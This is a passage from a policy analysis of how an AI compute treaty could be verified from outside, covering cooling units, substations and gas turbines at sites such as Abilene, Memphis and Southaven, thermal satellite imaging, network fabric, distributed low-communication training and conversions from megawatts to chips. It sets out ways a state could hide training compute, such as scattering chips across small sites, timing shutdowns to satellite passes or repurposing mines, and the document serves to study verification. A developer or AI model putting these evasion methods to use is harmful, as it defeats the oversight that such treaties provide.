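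Moving cooling equipment indoors is of limited use for hiding it, because the heat still has to get out. But a roof with open sides could cover the fans and let the air through, much as the American shelters over Minuteman silos hid the work underneath. A site could also release hot water into a river, which needs no fans. Epoch AI notes that this can harm wildlife and that the United States regulates it under the Clean Water Act, but a government evading a treaty could exempt its own site. The warm water might still show up in thermal images. Storing heat underground can smooth out the demand for cooling, but according to *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, it is often difficult on a large scale.

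### Cooling under the four tests

Outdoor cooling equipment at a large site is usually visible, and it is easier to observe than a missile in a silo because it cannot work under a sealed lid. Small sites are hard to pick out because many ordinary buildings also use chillers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, central chillers serve 19 per cent of the floor space in American commercial buildings.

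Chips cannot run unless their heat is removed, but no single type of cooling equipment is essential. A treaty that listed only cooling towers and air-cooled chillers would not cover Amazon's standard buildings or any site cooled by river water.

The weakest point of cooling equipment as something to count is that it can be installed quickly. At Omaha's second building, three towers were in place on 29 July 2024, and Epoch AI judged the building operational on 19 November, less than four months later. An outsider watching the land and the roof would have known about the building much earlier. But if a hall already had enough power and too little cooling, new towers might be the only warning, and they could appear only a few months before the chips started running.

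Counting cooling units is clearly better than counting halls on the remaining test, whether each unit can serve only a bounded amount of equipment. A tower or chiller can remove heat only up to a maximum rate, and analysts who identify the unit correctly can usually estimate that rate to within a factor of two. When they misidentified the equipment at Fairwater, their estimate was off by a factor of about four.

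## Power supply and electricity use

Analysts estimate a data centre's megawatts from its cooling equipment because they rarely have meter readings. Power supply equipment is more direct evidence, and much of it is also outdoors. But a data centre's "power" can mean at least three things, and people often quote one when they mean another.

### Supply capacity, facility power and draw

Supply capacity is the most power a site could receive from the grid and its own generators. Facility power is the most that its computers, cooling and other equipment could use. Draw is what the equipment is using now. For more than a brief moment:

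draw ≤ the smaller of supply capacity and facility power

Suppose a data centre has a 300-megawatt substation and enough equipment to use 200 megawatts, but currently draws 140. A reporter could accurately call it a 300-, 200- or 140-megawatt data centre. The owner could also add 100 megawatts of equipment without expanding the substation.

| Quantity | Evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
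| Supply capacity | Substations, transmission lines, on-site turbines | Spare transformers, buried cables, a substation that serves a neighbour |
| Facility power | Cooling equipment, backup generators, permits | Backup for only part of the site, outdated plans |
| Draw | Utility records, thermal images | Missing records, a picture of one unusual moment |

The electricity a site actually draws is the hardest power figure to learn from outside. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates the sites' capacities, then uses load scenarios to estimate their consumption. This method is reasonable for a national estimate, but it would not show whether a particular site had broken a limit.

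### Reading the equipment

A switchyard can look like a substation, but it only routes power and usually has no transformers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts may see thick cables running from a substation to the server hall, but some sites bury them.

The Federation tested how much an analyst can learn from a substation's size at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In July 2024 the city's utility labelled two substations on a satellite picture, an existing one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A picture from October 2025 shows a third, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's announcement in May that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts that autumn. But the inference relied on a labelled substation at the same site, and without one an analyst would have had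 much less evidence.

On-site gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and large air filters, usually in neat rows. They are becoming more common because a grid connection can take years. Epoch AI reports that at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will burn gas on site to avoid that wait. Two of those sites, with 4.2 gigawatts planned between them, have no grid supply listed.

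The power plant may also be away from the data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 946 megawatts of IT power for xAI's larger Memphis data centre, whose turbines are across the state border in Mississippi. An analyst who looked only at the land around the server halls would miss them.

Backup generators are better evidence of facility power. In the United States they normally need an air-quality permit because they burn diesel, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Owners often install enough to run the whole site at its peak. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. At those sites, generator capacity gives only a rough minimum for peak power.

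### Six estimates for Abilene

Evidence about OpenAI's Abilene campus is plentiful, and Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Estimates for all eight buildings together range from 1,112 to 1,520 megawatts, and the chosen value gives 1,176. The highest estimate is 37 per cent above the lowest, a gap of 408 megawatts, or almost the power of three buildings. This is good agreement for outside estimates, but a government that relied on the lowest figure could overlook a great deal of equipment.

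The substations offer a simple check. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes one of 200 megawatts and another of 1 gigawatt. If both serve the campus, they can supply 150 megawatts per building, very close to Epoch's 147. But Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, puts the initial capacity of the on-site gas turbines at 360 megawatts. Adding those gives a different answer:

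(200 + 1,000) ÷ 8 = 150 megawatts per building

(200 + 1,000 + 360) ÷ 8 = 195 megawatts per building

A satellite picture shows the turbines but not whether the owner plans to run them alongside grid power or keep them in reserve. An analyst who added the turbines' capacity to the grid supply would overestimate the facility's power by about a third.

The smaller substation shows the opposite problem. It was the only one finished in September 2025, and Epoch AI judged it sufficient for the first two buildings. Those buildings could use 147 megawatts each, or 294 in total, well above the substation's 200. They must therefore have drawn less than their full capacity or taken some power from the gas turbines, five of which were already in place.

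Pictures also didn't reliably show when the next buildings started operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI listed them as running from 1 April. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched the IT power of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI then moved the date for the other two to late May, according to its *Changelog*. For the three weeks before Oracle's post, Epoch AI's figure for running capacity had been twice what the post implied.

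In September 2026 Oracle said that six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts had been delivered. This exactly matches the 103 megawatts of IT power per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. The match is encouraging, but it is not an independent check because the two companies are partners in the project, and neither figure measures how much power the buildings actually use.

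### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Outsiders have already counted a data centre's power equipment and compared it with an official number. In June 2024 xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus, its first Memphis site. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the turbines, asked the county health department for their permits, and the department found none. The center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of what followed.

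The group arranged a flight over the site, and in April 2025 its photographs showed 35 turbines. xAI had applied in January for a permit for 15. Days later the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so the group sent up another aircraft with a thermal camera. Its images of 24 April showed more than 30 turbines in operation.

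The turbines' legal status was less clear than their number. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 turbines clearly violated them. The permit papers cited by Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, do not support this. They show that xAI applied for a permit on 3 January 2025 and that the county issued it on 2 July, so no turbine at the site had a permit in April. The health department maintained that the turbines did not need one because they were temporary.

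xAI removed the unpermitted turbines that summer. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, it had already planned to remove some of them because a new substation was supplying 150 megawatts. A satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 by then permitted. In December the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal against the permit and the county's treatment of the turbines, on the ground that the matter was moot.

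By then xAI was doing the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. The state regulator had told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and therefore exempt if each stayed less than 12 months. A consultant for xAI told the regulator in August that the plan was for 16. Pallone gives these later counts from court papers:

| Date | Turbines at Southaven |
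|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 |
| 6 January 2026 | at least 27 |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 |
| June 2026 | at least 60 |

The company can generate at least 1,445 megawatts with the turbines. It added 30 of them between 24 March and 9 May 2026, or about two every three days.

Noise complaints from neighbours in November 2025 were the first public sign that turbines were running at Southaven. Eighteen turbines had been on site since August, visible to satellites. Detection was slow even in a country with a free press and active campaigners, apparently because nobody was looking there.

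The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said that view did not bind the court. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not find xAI liable.

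The two sides argued about whether a turbine on a trailer counts. They had little reason to argue about the number of turbines, which anyone with an aircraft could check. SALT I raised the same classification problem with the new Soviet silos of 1973. Satellites found the silos quickly, but the two governments took about four years to classify them. At Southaven, the ruling on mobile sources came 14 months after the first turbines, and by then the number of turbines had more than tripled.

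The US Environmental Protection Agency issued new standards covering temporary turbines in January 2026, before the ruling. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months does not count as temporary for any part of its operation (EPA 2026). The standards also exempt some portable turbines, but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* notes that owners cannot use the exemption until the agency writes emission standards for such machines. In an AI treaty, a two-year allowance would leave time for a very large training run, though it may suit air pollution law.

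### What thermal images can resolve

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off day and night. A camera on a drone or low-flying aircraft can pick out a single turbine. At Southaven, a journalist from the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone above the trees and saw exhaust stacks that looked like "giant burning candles". According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, it then asked several experts, including a former director of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, to confirm that the turbines were running and help establish how many.

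Satellite images show much less detail. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is unusually sharp for a thermal satellite. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so even one of the 6.1-metre fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site would fill fewer than three pixels. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller would blur together, so the satellite might show that a row of chillers was warm, but not how many fans were turning.

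The main public thermal image of a data centre shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it in December 2025, but according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, most likely took it in 2023. SatVu says heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active.

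That is plausible, but SatVu sells the pictures. Neither that article nor Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, gives any meter readings to compare with the image. No independent test of satellite thermal imaging at an AI data centre appears to be public, and the Federation of American Scientists lists the subject as future work. The nearest evidence comes from a gas export plant, where two HotSat-2 pictures showed different turbines running at different times, according to SatVu's *Hot or Not*.

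Analysts can tell from a thermal image whether a machine is on more easily than they can measure its load. The image records how warm a surface looks, but the heat leaving a chiller also depends on how much air its fans move. Cooling towers are even harder to judge because they shed much of their heat by evaporating water and can stay fairly cool in the process. Analysts would need to calibrate the images against sites with known power draw to convert brightness into megawatts.

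Thermal satellites could also look for warm water from a site cooled by a river or the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes how satellites tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. But that plant generates about 5,900 megawatts and releases its water from one point at the surface. A data centre with a fiftieth of that power, or one that spreads its warm water at depth, would leave a much fainter trace. HotSat-2 also lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air, and the satellites that have them take much coarser pictures.

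An owner could also time shutdowns to the satellite's passes, as with cooling fans. SatVu says a future group of satellites could return up to 20 times a day, which would make timed shutdowns more disruptive. Until then, a single thermal image that shows a cool site is weak evidence that the site is idle.

### Bitcoin mines and other false alarms

Riot Platforms' bitcoin mine at Rockdale is also a good example of a false alarm. It uses about 700 megawatts, nearly as much as the IT power of the whole Abilene campus, and has substations, cooling equipment and a great deal of waste heat. But its machines are built for a single kind of calculation and cannot train AI models.

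Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. All 137 together have about half the combined facility power of the 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database.

Electricity records would not easily distinguish data centres from some other types of site. Most offices and shops use more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the same is true of cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with heavy refrigeration and factories that run continuously.

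How much this matters depends on how small a site the treaty has to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Inspectors could perhaps work through a list of that length, even with mines and factories added. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, the list would include ordinary commercial customers, of which there are millions. Without inspectors, the use of even one 75-megawatt mine could remain uncertain for years.

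Cryptocurrency mines, like halls built for ordinary computing, could help a government prepare for breakout. An owner could replace the mining machines with AI servers and keep the substation and grid connection, though the new servers might need different cooling. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, was once a cryptocurrency mining company.

### Records that stay with the other side

The best evidence of a site's electricity use is the utility's meter. Hourly readings over a year would show when the site started, how hard it ran and whether it stopped. But the utility is subject to the laws of the country where the site is, and the government often owns it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class power monitoring as needing the utility's cooperation. A government that wanted to hide a site could withhold the readings or supply false ones.

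National electricity statistics would not reveal a hidden site that drew 100 megawatts. The United States uses an average of very roughly 450 gigawatts, so the site would account for about 0.02 per cent of the total. Ordinary errors in the figures could easily be larger than that.

When a data center has its own power plant, even honest utility records understate its electricity use. Before the new Memphis substation opened, the existing one could supply Colossus with only 8 megawatts, and turbines powered the first group of chips. By mid-June 2024, according to Pallone, xAI had at least 16 turbines there with a capacity of 105 megawatts. The utility's records alone would have shown a modest industrial customer at what became one of the world's largest AI clusters.

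A gas-fired plant still needs fuel, so a pipeline operator would have its own records, but those would also be in the other country. The exhaust is harder to hide, since satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide, which turbines emit. But one study of Memphis using NASA data, cited by the Southern Environmental Law Center, found that nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3 per cent after xAI arrived. Cars and factories in a city emit it too, so such a small rise would be unlikely to lead an outside observer to the right building.

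### Power under the four tests

Large substations and turbines are easy to see, but their purpose and owner may be hard to determine. They are least informative at old industrial sites. xAI put Colossus in a former factory and its Southaven turbines on the site of a former power plant. A government could also close a smelter and give its electricity to a server hall next door. Satellites would show the new hall and its cooling equipment, but the power lines would look unchanged.

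Electricity meets the test of necessity better than any particular building or type of cooling, because chips can run in a tent or beside a river but not without power. That power can come from different sources, however. Limiting only grid connections would push owners towards gas turbines, and vice versa, so a ceiling in megawatts would have to cover both.

The greatest weakness of a limit on installed power is that some generating capacity can be added quickly. Large substations take time to build. The 1-gigawatt substation at Abilene was unfinished in September 2025 and still only close to complete in mid-January. Trailer-mounted turbines arrive much faster. Southaven went from at least 495 megawatts to at least 1,445 between April and June 2026, an increase about equal to the IT power of Colossus 2. According to Pallone, Musk has also spent around $1 billion on a company with one of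 the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines. Like spare missiles in a warehouse, such a fleet would not breach a limit on installed power until trucks delivered it.

Power does best on the last test because a transformer or turbine has a rated maximum, usually listed in the manufacturer's data, and cannot run far above it for long. If a rival has found every source of supply, it can calculate a firm upper limit on the electricity that reaches the chips, although the amount of computing per megawatt depends on the chips.

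## Network fabric and scattered sites

A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there. Whether those chips can train a large AI model together depends on the network fabric, meaning the switches, cables and optical links that connect them. A big cluster needs a lot of this equipment, but almost all of it is indoors, and newer training methods can work over much slower links.

### Why the chips need fast links

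A large model does not fit on one chip. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 8,560 gigabytes in total, and an Nvidia B200 chip has about 200 gigabytes. The model therefore needs at least 44 chips, before counting working data.

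Developers use many more chips than that to finish sooner. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, and all apply the same update. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that this happens at every step and that no copy can move on until the others are ready. Slow links would leave expensive chips idle most of the time.

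### From the rack to the region

Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio has every layer of network fabric. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes units of 72 GPUs, spread over two racks and linked so closely that they act as a single processor. Each GPU also has two network cards for traffic to other racks, with a combined speed of 800 gigabits per second. A further layer connects GPUs in different buildings and regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026).

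| Layer | Equipment | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack or a pair of racks | Short, very fast cables | Nothing |
| Between racks in a hall | Switches, optical links, some copper | Nothing once the roof is on |
| Between buildings | Bundles of optical fibre | Trenches, while they are open |
| Between regions | Long-distance fibre | Construction on new routes, nothing on existing ones |

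The links between buildings can carry a great deal of data. Techstrong IT puts the capacity between a pair of Meta's regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second. The lower figure equals the combined full network speed of 20,000 of the GPUs at Prometheus. Over distances of 3 to 10 kilometres, each pair of fibres carries only one connection, according to ZenML's *Scaling network infrastructure to support AI workload growth at hyperscale*, a summary of a Meta talk. At 800 gigabits per second per connection, 16 petabits per second would take 20,000 pairs of fibres.

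Laying that much fibre can involve digging. Converge Digest reports that Meta dug new trenches when it turned five neighbouring data centres into one cluster of 129,000 H100s. A satellite might detect such work, as one detected the first roadworks at Ajman. But a trench could also be for water or power, and once it is closed, a satellite image does not show whether it holds a dozen fibres or 40,000.

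An owner who leases existing fibre may not need to dig trenches to connect sites. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network equipment vendor DriveNets, describes two data centres 83 kilometres apart that run as one cluster. Meta plans to join regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on such links, because the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Analysts who count each campus as a separate cluster will therefore be wrong more often.

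### Switches and transceivers per thousand chips

If the amount of fabric closely tracked the number of chips, purchases of network equipment might reveal the size of a chip stock. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes switches with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, and a three-tier fabric for large AI clusters. The rough estimate below combines those figures with a textbook layout called a fat tree, in which every chip can send at full speed to any other. Meta's actual parts list may differ.

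Each GPU takes up one port. Switches in the first and second tiers use half their ports for links down towards the chips and half for links up. The top tier uses all 64 for links down. For every 1,000 chips in a full-sized fabric:

first tier: 1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 31 switches

second tier: 1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 31 switches

top tier: 1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 16 switches

The total is about 78. There are also 1,000 links below each tier, and an optical link needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. That makes 3 × 1,000 × 2 = 6,000 transceivers. Other reasonable designs need far fewer:

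| Design | Switches per 1,000 chips | 800-gigabit transceivers per 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all optical, up to 65,536 chips | 78 | 6,000 |
| The same, with copper cables from the chips to the first switches | 78 | 4,000 |
| Two tiers, all optical, up to 2,048 chips | 47 | 4,000 |
| Two tiers, copper to the first switches, half the speed per chip, up to 8,192 chips | 23 | 1,000 |

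A country that bought 6 million transceivers could therefore have connected anywhere from 1 million to 6 million chips. Switches with more ports would widen the range. Ordinary data centres also buy this equipment. Meta, for example, uses the same switches for its AI clusters and for the networks that carry its everyday traffic.

Satellites cannot count network equipment. A government would need sales records, declarations or inspectors, and with that kind of access it could ask about the chips directly. Fabric records would still be a useful cross-check, because an owner who under-reported chips would also have to falsify the records of network purchases to match.

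### Training with slow links

Scattered sites can train a model over slow links if they communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, perhaps 20 or 1,000, before the sites combine their changes. They can also compress what they send.

At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes to a model with 91 billion parameters is 182 gigabytes. Sending it would take about four hours over a 100-megabit connection, which is slower than the average American household's download speed. Compressing the changes by a factor of 150 cuts the time to about a minute and a half. If the site sends an update only once every 20 steps or so, it can spend nearly all its time computing.

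The largest published run of this kind is *Covenant-72B* (2026), in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. They compressed updates by a factor of 146, and the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but those had different data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scattering the chips. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.

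Google's comparisons are cleaner. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight loosely connected groups of chips. The models matched conventionally trained versions, and training them took about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also worked with a mix of chip types. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, without loss on standard benchmarks.

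An October 2026 experiment, described in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), did less well. It trained a small model across three supercomputers. Communication overhead was only 6 per cent when the sites synchronised every 1,000 steps, but the model's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for a central run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, is easier to divide between sites. One site can generate the practice attempts while another updates the model, and only the new parameters need to travel in bulk. In *TensorHub* (2026), engineers split the work this way between two data centres. Even with a simple transfer method, each chip in the second data centre waited only 7.8 seconds for an update.

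### How far small sites could go

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asked what a determined developer could do with sites too small to require registration under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published that draft. In the simulations, each site has a 100-megabit connection and no more computing power than 16 H100s, and training can last about two years.

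| Computing achieved, after losses from scattering | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computing lost to scattering | Central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 20% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 63% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 85% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 61% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

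Most of the loss from scattering usually comes from averaging the changes to many copies of the model, each trained on different text, because the average can be worse than any one copy's changes. In the largest network, each pair of sites shares one copy, which halves the number of copies to average. The last column also accounts for the sites' limited memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model that a central cluster could match with about a fifth of the computing.

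Rahman extrapolated the efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. The simulations also assume plenty of fresh training text and no late or broken sites. Rahman thinks the broad finding is robust but the exact figures above 10^26 operations are very uncertain.

The simulations probably overstate how hard it is to evade a count based on satellite pictures, because even a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to spot from orbit. An owner could put 100,000 H100-equivalents in 100 such sites, compared with 6,250 sites at 16 per site. Rahman finds that costs rise much more slowly when sites can be larger.

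*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists obstacles including unreliable links, firewalls and incompatible software at institutions that no single operator controls. A volunteer project has to tolerate these, but a government that owned all the sites could standardise the software and open the firewalls. It would still have to maintain equipment in many places.

### Whether anyone would notice

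MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret network of this kind would very probably be found. Governments would locate most existing chips when the treaty began, leaving few to hide. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one might reveal it. Inspectors who found one site might trace the others through it. MIRI also proposed that any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s be registered, because developers could otherwise use older chips with plenty of memory to hold larger models at each site.

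The post and Rahman's full report, published a month later, don't entirely agree. In the report, a run of 10^25 operations needs 34 sites and a run of 10^26 needs 4,706, far fewer than tens of thousands. The post says the memory rule nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while the report puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 operations. Both say evasion under the rule would require about five times as many sites.

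That increase could make discovery much more likely. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 29 per cent in a network of 34 sites and 82 per cent in a network of 170. But a state that can silence technicians at one site can probably do so at all of them. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but of low effectiveness against states, and rates no measure above "medium" against a state. The report relies on combining several measures.

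Watching internet traffic would help little, because the simulated sites can train with less than 40 megabits per second of encrypted traffic and vary its timing without slowing the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could still look for suspicious patterns, though a competent adversary might evade them. If the memory rule proved too weak, the paper would either lower the cluster size that triggers monitoring, which would make inspections more intrusive, or turn to intelligence agencies.

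*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The objection goes too far for now, because large runs still need specialised chips that few companies make, but it is a good argument against relying on what buildings look like. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also expect low-communication training to make runs harder to detect, whether one developer spreads a run over several clusters or many volunteers contribute their own machines.

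MIRI's case for detection relies on chip records, informants and inspectors, and very little on visible infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, partly because many sites can function as a single data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat ruling out large, scattered collections of chips as a separate verification task and satellite images as a supplement.

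### Fabric under the four tests

Network fabric is hard to observe. The equipment inside a hall is hidden, and a trench between halls is visible only temporarily and reveals little about capacity.

The most efficient training of large models requires fast links between chips, but some other uses do not. After training, separate groups of chips can each run a copy of the model and answer users with little traffic between groups. A million chips above a ceiling could do this at hundreds of unconnected sites. A limit on network fabric would therefore restrict some uses of a chip stock but not its size.

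New fibre routes take time to dig, which gives some warning. Switches and transceivers give almost none, because an owner can store them indoors and install them in a finished hall. Two campuses with spare fibre between them could become one cluster without any visible construction.

A silo holds one missile, but a switch with a fixed number of ports can serve different numbers of chips, because the owner decides how much bandwidth each chip gets. Halving that bandwidth lets the same switches serve twice as many chips, but it slows training.

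## How many chips a megawatt can stand for

Even a firm limit on a country's electricity does not cap its computing power, because chips become more efficient with every generation, and old and new chips look the same from outside the building. The limit also does not cover chips in storage.

### From megawatts to chips

When Epoch AI knows a site's IT power but not how many chips it has, it estimates the number with this formula:

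chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the most that one chip can draw for a sustained period. Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to the power of its AI chips, and it accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and network parts. IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip.

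Nvidia's data sheets supply the rest. The H100 can draw 700 watts, and an eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.82 times as much as its eight chips. The B200, from the next generation, can draw 1,200 watts in the NVL72 rack. For that rack the two overheads multiply to 1.74. A hall with 100 megawatts (100,000 kilowatts) of IT power can therefore run:

H100: 100,000 ÷ (0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 chips

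B200: 100,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

A B200 can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the 48,000 B200s amount to about 121,000 H100-equivalents. An owner who replaced all the H100s in such a hall with B200s would have 75 per cent more computing power but 30 per cent fewer chips, and so would appear to have cut back under a limit on the number of chips.

For the B200, the formula gives 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That is close to the roughly 1,240 implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Abilene campus, where the developer published the number of GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge what satellites can find using the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, but the power needed depends on the chip. By the formula, 10,000 actual H100s need about 14.5 megawatts, while the same computing power in B200s needs a little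 over 8. The B200 cluster would fall below the size that their satellite evidence covers.

Leaving out overheads overstates how many chips a megawatt can power. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips required over 10 gigawatts, which suggests about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the 10 gigawatts covers only the chips. Multiplying by 1.74 to include overheads raises the IT power to about 17 gigawatts and lowers the world average to roughly 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

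### Horinger and Omaha

Few sites have the average computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. It estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. An analyst who applied Horinger's ratio to Omaha would underestimate its computing power by more than 40 per cent.

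The difference will grow if Epoch AI's projections for 2028 are right. Omaha would reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Its electrical power would rise 1.7 times and its computing capacity 4.5 times. Horinger would reach 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts, or about 400 per megawatt, which is fewer per megawatt than it has today.

Horinger's ratio falls because of one planned building, which would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI again assumes a rack occupancy of about 76 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei made the pieces of silicon in the 950 smaller than those in its previous chip, probably because small pieces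 are less likely to contain a defect.

An equal limit in megawatts would therefore allow very unequal amounts of computing power. At the ratios projected for 2028, each megawatt at Omaha would support almost six times as much as one at Horinger. China could ask for more megawatts to offset its weaker chips, much as the Soviet Union got higher launcher ceilings in 1972.

The number of chips per megawatt varies less than the chips' computing power. The 76,000 Ascends would come to about 560 per megawatt, compared with 480 for the B200 and 690 for the H100. Power is a fair guide to the number of chips of this size. It works less well for small, low-power chips, such as some of Google's older TPUs, because a megawatt can run many more of them.

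All of these figures are estimates, not measurements from inside the halls. For both campuses, Epoch AI first estimated the electrical power, then calculated the computing power from the chips the owner probably had at the time. It assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold, so for a Google building that opened in early 2026 it assumes the two newest kinds of TPU. If the assumptions about their chips are right, the two campuses show how much computing power can differ between halls with equal electrical power, but they cannot prove that electrical power tracks computing power.

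### One building, ten times the computing

Omaha is a good illustration because Epoch AI gives all five of its buildings the same IT power, 79 megawatts. Subtracting each total from the next shows what it expects each building to hold:

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
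| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing power of the first. Similarly, replacing an SS-9 missile with a MIRVed SS-18 could multiply the warheads in a silo by up to ten.

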